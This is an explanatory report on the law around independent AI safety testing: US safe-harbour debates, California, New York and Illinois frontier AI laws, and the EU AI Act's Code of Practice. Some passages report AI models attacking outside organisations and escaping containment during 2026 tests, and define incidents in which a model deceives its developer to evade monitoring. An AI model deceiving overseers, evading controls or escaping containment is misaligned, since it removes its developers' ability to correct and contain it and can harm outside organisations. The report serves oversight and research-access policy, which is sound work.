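People who look for flaws in ordinary software face the same laws but have more protection from them. In 2022 the US Department of Justice adopted a policy that "good-faith security research should not be charged" under the CFAA. The policy covers people who test for or correct security flaws, take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to improve security or safety. It doesn't stop companies from suing, so security researchers still rely on safe harbours for protection from lawsuits. They also have an exemption from section 1201, and according to the U.S. Copyright Office, nobody filed an objection when it came up for renewal in 2024. Protection is weaker in the EU, which requires its members to criminalise cyberattacks but only encourages them to protect researchers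 who act in good faith.

Much AI testing falls outside these protections because it does not look for security flaws in the usual sense, such as a way into another user's account. A tester who shows that a model discriminates, or that it would help someone build a cyber weapon, may not have found such a flaw.

AI researchers therefore asked the Copyright Office for an exemption of their own. The Justice Department's computer-crime section supported the request, but the Register of Copyrights recommended refusing it. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, accepted the Register's recommendation, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes an Office official as saying that the refusal was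 not a judgement on the proposed research.

The Register's main reason was that section 1201 did not apply to the usual techniques, so testers did not need an exemption. Granting one might imply that everyone else who used those techniques was breaking the law. She also found no specific example of research abandoned because of section 1201. In her view, the companies' control over their own platforms held testers back, rather than section 1201.

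Researchers can cite this reasoning if a company threatens them, so the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomes it, although its co-author Harley Geiger had argued for the exemption at the Office's hearings. But the decision protects testers less than an exemption would. It covers only the techniques the Office considered, does not change the CFAA, and would not stop a court from reading section 1201 differently. Researchers who break encryption to study something other than security probably still violate the section. The Office reviews exemptions every three years, so the next decision is due in 2027.

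### The safe harbour proposal

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for a safe harbour for AI testing. Longpre and colleagues propose a version that would protect testers from both lawsuits and account suspensions.

Under the legal part of the proposal, a company would treat good-faith testing as authorised under the CFAA, bring no claim under the copyright act, and waive any of its terms that forbid the research. The company could not be the sole judge of whether testing was done in good faith. These promises would not protect a tester from criminal prosecution, because only a government can rule that out.

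Under the technical part, a company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, even if the results might embarrass it. It would also offer a transparent appeals process and restore wrongly suspended accounts. It could let universities or nonprofits approve testers instead of choosing them itself. Each institution would have its own access keys and answer for any misuse of them. The University of Michigan already plays a similar role for researchers who want Meta's social media data.

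The technical part addresses suspensions, the better-documented problem. People testing AI have been suspended, whereas the legal threats that Longpre and colleagues cite come from conventional security research and from a copyright dispute between the *New York Times* and OpenAI. They write that legal protection would not prevent suspensions, and the Register quoted them on this when she rejected the exemption.

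### Could a safe harbour protect criminals?

A criminal could claim to be a researcher, and a company may be unable to tell the difference. Anthropic faced a similar problem in 2026 with biologists who were using its Claude model rather than testing it. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, one scientist wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus and study traits such as how easily it spreads. The users had hidden their locations and the purpose of their work. Anthropic could not determine whether they meant harm, but it closed their accounts.

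Supporters of a safe harbour reply that it would protect only testers who stayed within the systems the company had opened to testing, left other people's data alone, reported flaws promptly and kept the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Brundage and colleagues propose similar conditions and also oppose blanket immunity.

This is a good answer for lawsuits, because a court can examine what the tester did. It is weaker for suspensions, because if a company leaves an attacker's account open while it investigates, the attacker may get what he wants before it finishes. Longpre and colleagues accept that it is difficult to tell researchers from attackers, so they suggest vetting testers in advance or reviewing suspensions afterwards.

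Safety testing can create additional risk because a published jailbreak can reach people who would never have found it themselves. Testers agree to delay publication partly for that reason. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) claims too much when it says that testing adds no risk because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway.

Vetting may also exclude capable people without a university post, and companies may avoid partners who criticise them. But developers have relaxed enforcement when someone else controlled the testing environment. At the 2023 DEF CON hacking conference, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Cohere provided test versions of their models that people could use without being banned for inappropriate prompts. The organisers supplied secure laptops and a procedure for disclosing flaws.

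### What has changed since 2024

OpenAI widened its safe harbour to cover some safety research after reading a draft of the proposal. Anthropic later began paying for reports of new jailbreaks that work across many requests and could expose dangerous knowledge, for example about biological weapons. Other companies told Klyman and his co-authors that they would not change their policies until a government made them.

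*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) endorsed a safe harbour like the one for security testers, but its recommendation did not bind developers. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that pay people to report software flaws, published a standard set of protections for AI testing. According to CyberScoop, the framework builds on the Justice Department's 2022 policy and extends to AI safety research. Companies choose whether to adopt it.

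In June 2026, OpenAI was still inviting good-faith hackers to report vulnerabilities and paying for some of their findings. By October, users could appeal account suspensions at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to Kiến Thức's *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản*. Anthropic's users had to log in with the suspended account to reach the appeal form, if they still could. The companies had published no common deadline for deciding appeals.

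That month OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher known as log4j for "Cyber Abuse". The researcher had used OpenAI's tools while examining the software on a Samsung television, but denied using them to find or exploit vulnerabilities. An OpenAI engineer called such blocks largely accidental and said the company was fixing the problem, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*. After 11 days and much public criticism, OpenAI apologised and restored the account, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026). The researcher was studying a television rather than the model, but someone testing the model could lose an account in the same way and might not be able to draw public attention to it.

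## US state laws on disclosure, audits and whistleblowers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to publish how they manage the most severe risks from their models and to report serious incidents to the state. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the other two will apply from January 2027. The laws give researchers outside the companies more published information but little new access to models, and neither California nor New York gives independent testers a safe harbour.

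### From SB 1047 to three state laws

California's first attempt, SB 1047, was more ambitious. The 2024 bill by Senator Scott Wiener would have required developers of especially advanced models to assess their risks under the supervision of a new Frontier Model Division, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*. Some academics opposed it, including Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who argued in *Fortune* that it would hamper university research by making companies less willing to release models that academics could download and study. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so her prediction was never tested.

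Newsom then convened the experts who wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and Wiener drafted SB 53 to carry out their recommendations. Legislators narrowed the bill to win over opponents. The same committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that they dropped compulsory audits, whistleblower protection for contractors, and public disclosure of risk assessments for models that developers use internally. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The committee's earlier *SB 53* analysis shows that the audits would have begun only in 2030, to give a young auditing industry time to grow.

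New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was narrowed in much the same way. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law omits the audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the last amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois then went further than either state. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the state's SB 315 requires yearly outside audits and that Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

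The new laws largely avoid the dispute over universities. New York exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state. California has no such exemption, but its law covers only developers that train, or intend to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A university laboratory that makes small changes to someone else's model is probably not covered, because it uses far less computing itself.

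### What developers must publish and report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Illinois Senate passed, share much of their wording. All three use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Most of the duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, which must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains the two starting dates in Illinois.

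| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Safety framework (large developers) | Publish, follow and review yearly; justify material changes within 30 days | Same, with more detail | Same as California |
| New model | Publish a report by the time of release | Same | Same, with risk summaries that software can read |
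| Risks from internal use (large developers) | Summary to the state, normally every three months | Same | Same |
| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened | Same as New York |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tell a suitable authority within 24 hours | Same | Same |
| Outside audit (large developers) | None | None | Yearly |
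| Special whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

These duties concern "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The resulting documents will therefore contain little new material for researchers who study whether chatbots discriminate.

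A safety framework must explain how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous and how it protects the model from theft. It must also describe the developer's approach to using outside evaluators. But the Assembly committee observed that SB 53 sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A developer must explain whether and how it manages the risks, and it can apparently comply by honestly describing a modest plan.

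When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The public can compare these reports across companies, which puts some pressure on a developer that gives outside evaluators no access, but the laws do not give evaluators a right to access. Giving outsiders a model mainly for evaluation does not count as a release, so the developer can do this without publishing a report first, which removes one possible obstacle to access.

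Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can without defeating its purpose, and keep the unredacted text for five years. These rules apply to what developers publish, and neither California nor New York limits the redaction rights that developers write into their contracts with evaluators.

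The public sees much less about models that companies use internally. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that SB 53 requires developers to summarize the risks of these models regularly but does not specify what information about the models they should disclose. They suggest reporting, for example, how long the models work without human direction and what share of changes to the systems that train new models are reviewed by a human expert. They would share sensitive details only with regulators and trusted third parties, because publishing them could help competitors or show attackers how to get round safeguards.

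Even a detailed summary would not reach most researchers, because California exempts these summaries and incident reports from its public records law. Its Office of Emergency Services must report anonymised, combined information about incidents each year from January 2027. New York must do the same from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. Researchers may learn how many incidents developers reported, but not enough about any one incident to study its cause.

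California's penalty is up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, down from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Both states' penalties apply only to large developers, so a start-up that trains a frontier model before it has much revenue must report incidents but does not face these penalties if it fails to.

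SB 53 might also help researchers who lack computing power. It provides for a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would support research and, according to the Assembly committee, safety testing. But that part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

### The Illinois audits

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. This is the only duty in the three laws that gives an outsider other than a government official access to a developer's internal records.

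The developer can restrict how auditors use that access. It may require them to read documents on its premises, forbid them to copy or keep material, limit their note-taking, and bind them to confidentiality. Auditors may therefore learn a great deal that they cannot use in later research. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials also receive a redacted copy.

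Developers choose and pay their auditors, as employers do under New York City's Local Law 144. Illinois has stronger safeguards, because the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. The Illinois act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the term would cover the free computing credits that METR receives from companies it evaluates.

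The audit is also narrow in scope. The auditor must assess whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, including its own safety framework, and examine the internal controls meant to ensure compliance. The auditor need not judge whether the framework is good enough or test a model, so a developer that promises little will find it easier to pass. Demand for auditors may also draw people who could otherwise have been testing models.

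### Whom employees may tell

SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against them for a protected disclosure or use a contract to prevent one. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows either a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act's transparency rules.

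SB 53 also protects an employee only if she reports to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include outside evaluators, journalists or university researchers. If an employee told an outside evaluator such as METR that her company had skipped a test it had promised to run, the law would not protect that disclosure, even if the company had hired METR. It doesn't protect METR's staff either, because they are not the developer's employees and legislators removed contractors from the bill.

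An older Californian law protects more people. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code covers every employee, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a METR guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026). An engineer outside the safety team can tell a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with power to act that she believes her employer has broken the law. Since SB 53 requires large developers to follow their safety frameworks, she could also report a breach of a framework. But if she discovers a danger that breaks no law, section 1102.5 does not protect her, and she lacks the special protection that SB 53 gives covered employees. Section 1102.5 also does not cover disclosures to outside evaluators.

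SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. If a covered employee shows that her disclosure probably contributed to the punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way had she not made the disclosure. She can ask a court to issue a temporary order before the case ends, and the judge must consider how the retaliation might discourage her colleagues from speaking up. If she wins, the court can order the developer to pay her legal fees.

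Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. They must send the employee monthly updates and share the reports with the company's officers and directors every quarter, except that an officer or director accused in a report does not see it. From January 2027, the Attorney General must give the legislature a yearly anonymised summary of the disclosures he has reviewed, which may show whether employees are using the law.

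These laws better protect safety researchers inside companies who warn the government, but they don't help them share their evidence with other researchers.

### How developers describe changes to their frameworks

The safety frameworks are among the most useful documents that outside researchers get from these laws, because researchers can compare what a company promised with what it did. That is harder if the company changes its promises without saying so. Zhu found that developers' accounts of their revisions missed most of the material changes. He matched each commitment in one version of a framework with its counterpart in the next, and called a change material if it altered, for example, the commitment's scope, how binding it was or what would trigger it. He then checked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn about the change.

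Eight of the twelve revisions came with such an account, and they contained 392 material changes. Under Zhu's strict standard, the account had to identify both the change and its direction, and 252 changes failed. Under a lenient standard, the account only had to mention the general kind of commitment that had changed, and 118 changes (30 percent) failed.

The companies were less open about loosening commitments than about tightening them. Under the strict standard, their accounts left out 70 percent of the changes that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment and 52 percent of those that strengthened one. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version kept only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the 12 items in OpenAI's list of changes mentioned the change. Google DeepMind removed a numerical example, a doubling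 of the pace of progress, from one of its danger thresholds while announcing that it had "sharpened" the thresholds.

Zhu's figure of 75 percent for changes that weakened or removed commitments excludes 173 commitments that developers added. If these are included, the share falls to slightly less than half of all material changes, although a new commitment may not make up for the loss of an important old one.

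SB 53 does not seem to have made these accounts more complete. Developers' accounts missed 60 percent of the changes in three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67 percent in five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect, but Zhu offers a plausible reason for the lack of improvement. SB 53 requires a developer to justify a revision, which it can do without listing what it changed. He proposes requiring either a list of every material change and its direction or a marked-up copy showing every edit. Anthropic published marked-up copies for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest.

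xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. The last, completed in June 2026 when SB 53 was already in force, contained 44 material changes by Zhu's count. This does not establish a violation, because SB 53 leaves "material modification" undefined and applies the term to the framework as a whole, while Zhu counted changes to individual commitments.

A weakness of the study is that Anthropic's Claude models helped classify the changes, including those in Anthropic's own framework, and carried out the reliability checks. Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, but no other person independently classified any. The models often disagreed with him about whether an account had fully announced a change or only hinted at it, so the 64 percent figure is less certain than the general pattern.

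### Do disclosure duties discourage testing?

Polinsky and Shavell showed how a duty to disclose bad results can discourage a firm from testing. SB 53 creates some of this disincentive, because a large developer must publish summaries of the risk assessments it carries out under its framework. But the developer must also follow that framework, so it risks a penalty if it skips a test it promised to run. In the invented example where the duty to report made testing cost $1 million more than not testing, California's maximum penalty of $1 million would at most make the two choices cost the same, and only if the state was certain to catch a developer that skipped the test.

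A developer could also avoid both the test and the penalty by promising fewer tests, so the law may discourage commitments more than it discourages testing. Zhu's data do not show this effect. Across all twelve revisions, excluding new commitments, the share of material changes that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment was 78 percent before SB 53 took effect and 72 percent afterwards.

The incident rules interfere less with research. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it does not count, so researchers can test for it without creating a reportable incident.

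The exclusion does not cover deception that a company finds while monitoring a model's ordinary work, so a company that monitors less will have fewer such incidents to report. New York and Illinois make it harder than California does to delay an awkward investigation, because their 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident occurred, while California's 15-day deadline runs only from when the developer discovers it. Confidentiality also makes honest reporting less damaging to the developer, but it means researchers cannot learn from the report.

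Critics also object that the laws will move safety researchers into compliance work. In California, a large developer that releases six new models in a year must publish six reports, review its framework, and normally send the state four summaries of internal risks. Illinois will also require an audit. Some of this work would happen anyway, since the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, and a developer can put the required information in the technical document it issues with a model. Without figures on how safety staff spend their time, nobody can say how much research the remaining work displaces.

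SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk might also affect what researchers publish, because company lawyers may want to check more of what safety staff write. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. That should protect an honest researcher whose estimate proves wrong, but a cautious lawyer may still delay the paper.

Supporters of disclosure laws can reply that a common minimum protects companies that take safety seriously, because rivals can no longer gain an advantage by doing less. Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three laws as a de facto national standard, since developers will operate their models in all three states. The supporters' argument is good for disclosure, because no large developer can save money by refusing to publish a framework. It is weaker for safety testing, because the laws do not specify which tests a developer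 must run, so a rival can still publish a framework that requires little testing and follow it.

The minimum also may not last, because federal law can override SB 53. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that New York passed its law despite a White House order that sought to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. The European Union's code of practice comes closer to setting a minimum for testing. Kodama and Chen note that companies that sign it must have independent external evaluators assess each new frontier model, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already assessed.

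## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act goes further than the American state laws because it lets a regulator test a developer's models and, in extreme cases, take them off the market. It exempts much scientific research, but the exemptions may end when researchers publish a model or when a company starts using one internally. Developers can show they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which requires them to let outside evaluators examine a model before and after its release.

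The Act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and regulates "high-risk" systems in fields such as education, employment and law enforcement. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which are about as capable as the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. According to the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could begin enforcing them a year later.

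### Where the research exemptions stop

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts AI developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing (except in real-world conditions) and development on any AI before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Supplying a model for free counts as placing it on the market if the developer does so in the course of a commercial activity. A developer puts a system into service by supplying it to a customer for first use or starting to use it.

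Suppose a university laboratory builds an essay-marking system to study whether such systems treat non-native speakers unfairly. While the laboratory uses it only for that study, Article 2(6) exempts it from the Act. If the researchers try the system on a real examination, they may have to follow the Act's rules for real-world testing. They then publish a paper and upload the system to Hugging Face, as machine learning conferences encourage.

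In *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, Wernick and Meding (2025) argue that the upload may count as placing the system on the market, a step that Article 2(6) does not cover. The laboratory could then be responsible for the same risk management and documentation as a company. An open-source licence would not help, because the Act's exception for open-source systems excludes high-risk ones. Since the high-risk duties apply to complete systems, they advise researchers to publish only the underlying model and to state that others may use it only for research.

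Others could object that a university does not engage in commercial activity when it shares its research. The Commission's guidance on product law does not treat occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists as commercial. Wernick and Meding answer that "commercial activity" is broad enough to include professional work. The objection is persuasive for a single upload by a university, but less so for a company's research unit that publishes regularly and may later sell products based on the same work. The high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027, so for now any chilling effect would come from researchers anticipating them. Wernick and Meding make a legal argument and do not count how many researchers have withheld their work.

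They also argue that even in-house research on banned systems could be illegal, because the ban covers use as well as sale. That would worry a safety researcher who builds a manipulative chatbot to study manipulation. But this argument is hard to reconcile with Article 2(6), which seems to exclude systems built solely for research from the whole Act.

Developers of open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 2, publish the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. If the model has a suitable free licence and does not pose systemic risk, its developer is exempt from some documentation duties but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that developers of models that pose systemic risk do not get this exemption. The strictest rules therefore apply to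 the open models that safety researchers would most like to study. These rules may lead some developers not to publish the parameters, but they also require developers to look for dangers before a release that they cannot undo.

It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that a developer uses only internally, for example to write code for its next model. California's SB 53 explicitly covers such use, but the AI Act does not mention it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, calls the question open but argues that the Act usually applies. He works at Apollo Research, which tests frontier models.

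His argument relies on recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. Under the recital, a general-purpose model counts as being on the market if its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. Putting a system into service includes "own use in the Union". The Act could therefore cover a model if the developer's European staff use a coding assistant built on it.

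A developer might claim the Act's scientific research exemption, but Pistillo reads it narrowly. He compares it with EU chemicals law, which separates research to develop or improve a product from scientific research, meaning experiments under controlled conditions that use less than a tonne of a substance a year. On this reading, using a model to help build the next commercial model is product research, which the Act stops exempting once the model is in use.

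However, developers have good replies. Recitals are not binding, and recital 97 excludes models that a company uses for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that uses a model only in California can also argue that it has not put the model into service in the EU. Pistillo considers whether the Act might still apply if people in the EU use the model's output.

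Whether the Act covers models still in testing became an urgent question in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models attacked outside organisations during tests. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, some lawyers think it does not. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during a test, but do apply if the model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. If courts agree, a developer could lose the testing exemption when containment fails, which would give developers a stronger reason to contain dangerous tests and perhaps to run fewer of them.

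### What the Code requires of developers

Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. For models with systemic risk, its safety and security chapter requires signatories to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" before release, in addition to their own tests. After release, signatories must give "an adequate number of independent external evaluators with adequate free access" to the model.

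| | Evaluation before release | Access after release |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Outsiders with relevant expertise and good information security | Outsiders who meet criteria that the developer publishes |
| Access to the model | Whatever the tests need, including, where appropriate, its internal workings and a version with the fewest safeguards | The most capable released version and a counterpart with the fewest safeguards |
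| Time | At least 20 business days for most tests | None specified |
| Protection from retaliation | None specified | No legal or technical retaliation, under five conditions |
| Exceptions | A model "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one; no qualified evaluator found | A model "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one |

The guideline of 20 business days, or four weeks, is longer than the three weeks METR spent on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Evaluators also get adequate computing power and information such as the results of earlier tests. An evaluator counts as independent only if it does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management. As with the Illinois audits, it is unclear whether METR's free computing credits would count as dependence.

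The promise not to retaliate resembles the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, and would presumably stop a developer from closing an evaluator's account. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or threaten anyone with their findings. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, under which the developer "cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days". That is about six weeks, while security researchers usually keep a flaw confidential for 90 days. The developer can delay publication longer in exceptional cases, such as when publishing the findings would materially increase the danger.

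This protection would cover Maya, the doctoral student who tested a chatbot through an ordinary account, only if the developer had accepted her as an evaluator. Developers must publish the criteria they use to judge applications, but they write those criteria themselves.

The Code protects publication less clearly for evaluators who test a model before release. The developer must send any available report by these evaluators to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, in a way that lets the evaluators control the publication of their findings. This duty applies only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so an evaluation contract can still keep findings from the public. The developer must also write its own report on the model for the AI Office. The public sees at most a summary of that report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or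 reduce the risks.

People who work for a developer get a weaker assurance. The Code lists several examples of a healthy risk culture, and one is that the developer does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they learned through their work for the company. This would cover contractors, whom SB 53 does not protect. But because this is only an example, a developer could try to show in other ways that its culture is healthy.

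### When a developer can do without outsiders

A developer doesn't need outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For a model to qualify, the developer must foresee no materially different way in which it could cause the harm in question. The new model must also have no known differences that would make it more dangerous, and it must score no higher on suitable quick benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. A smaller, cheaper version of an existing model could meet these conditions, but a new flagship with much stronger hacking skills should not.

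The reference can be any model that was on the market before the Commission published the Code in July 2025, provided the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The older model qualifies even if outsiders never tested it. The developer makes the comparison itself but must justify the result to the AI Office.

A developer can also release a model without prior external evaluation if it searches early for a qualified evaluator and fails to appoint one. A public call open for 20 business days is one acceptable way to search. If the search fails, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. While the Code was still a draft, the European think tank interface argued in its *Position Statement* that a failed four-week search should be the only exception. It expected a firm requirement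 to give new evaluation organisations the certainty to enter the market. The final Code includes a similar exception but also exempts similarly safe models, which makes future demand for evaluators less predictable.

A developer can avoid these provisions by not signing the Code. It must still evaluate a model with systemic risk, but it may try to prove to the Commission that its own tests are enough.

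### How the Commission has used its powers

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million, while California's limit is $1 million per violation.

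The Commission usually begins with a request for information. A developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can be fined, and if the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The Commission sent its first requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One group of requests concerned copyright and training data. The other covered safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluation, so the Commission asked about outside evaluators within four weeks of gaining its powers. It sent requests to more than thirty companies but did not name them, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

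In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been over the summer, which European companies these had affected and how the two developers had changed their risk assessments. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) reports that the replies arrived on 24 November.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Those sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It had not fined either company.

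So far, the Commission's actions have given regulators more information but have not given independent researchers access to models. Confidentiality rules cover much of what developers send to the AI Office, so researchers may learn little from it.

### The gap between legal power and access

In May 2026, before its enforcement powers began, the Commission depended on developers' goodwill to see their most advanced models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model. The Commission had also met Anthropic four or five times about its restricted Claude Mythos Preview model, but they had not yet agreed on access. The UK AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos. A Commission spokesman would not say whether it had asked Anthropic for access.

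The AI Office now has the legal power it lacked in May, but it still has practical problems. When OpenAI made its offer, the Commission had not decided which department would use the model and did not explain how it would keep the access secure. In September it was still building secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them. Until it has those environments and enough skilled staff, the Commission will probably still need developers' help. Its power over models that developers use only internally also depends on how the exemptions are interpreted, which is still unsettled.

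The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives researchers a more direct route. Under Article 40, researchers can ask a national regulator to vet them for access to data from very large platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and be able to protect the data. Their project must help people understand systemic risks in the EU or assess measures to reduce them. If the regulator approves, it requires the platform to provide the data, and the researchers must publish their results free of charge. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) notes that the law also requires outside audits of very large platforms, in which auditors have access to source code and all relevant data.

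A vetted researcher could use Article 40 of the Digital Services Act to study how AI-written propaganda spreads on a social network, but not to make a developer let her test whether its model would write that propaganda. The AI Act gives her no equivalent way to apply for access, and under the Code the developer chooses its evaluators. A system like Article 40 for AI models would let a regulator approve researchers whom a developer might reject, although the regulator would have to protect dangerous models as well as personal data.

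### Duties on developers or on their customers

The Act's rules for high-risk systems will often apply to companies that adapt someone else's model to a particular use, such as marking examinations. The EU has postponed these rules until December 2027, and until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The rules for developers of general-purpose models already apply. An economic model by Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, published in PNAS in 2026, suggests that the opposite arrangement, with rules in force for the adapting companies but not for the developers, would be riskier.

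*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, a preprint, describes AI technology by its safety and its performance. A developer first builds a general-purpose system, and a specialist company then adapts it. The two bargain in advance over how to share the revenue. In this model, weak standards that apply only to the specialist can backfire across a wide range of settings.

In an invented example of how this could happen, the two companies share revenue equally, and buyers pay more for a safer product. The developer can spend $4 million to give the product 6 points of safety. If it does not, the specialist could add 4 points for $5 million, but would earn less by doing so.

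| Situation (all figures invented) | Safety | Revenue | Developer earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays for safety | 6 | $20m | $6m | $10m |
| Nobody pays for safety | 0 | $8m | $4m | $4m |
| A rule makes the specialist add safety | 4 | $16m | $8m | $3m |

Without a rule, the developer pays for safety because doing so raises its earnings from $4 million to $6 million. If the law requires the specialist to sell a product with at least 4 points of safety, the developer can stop paying and earn $8 million. The specialist meets the standard, but safety falls from 6 points to 4.

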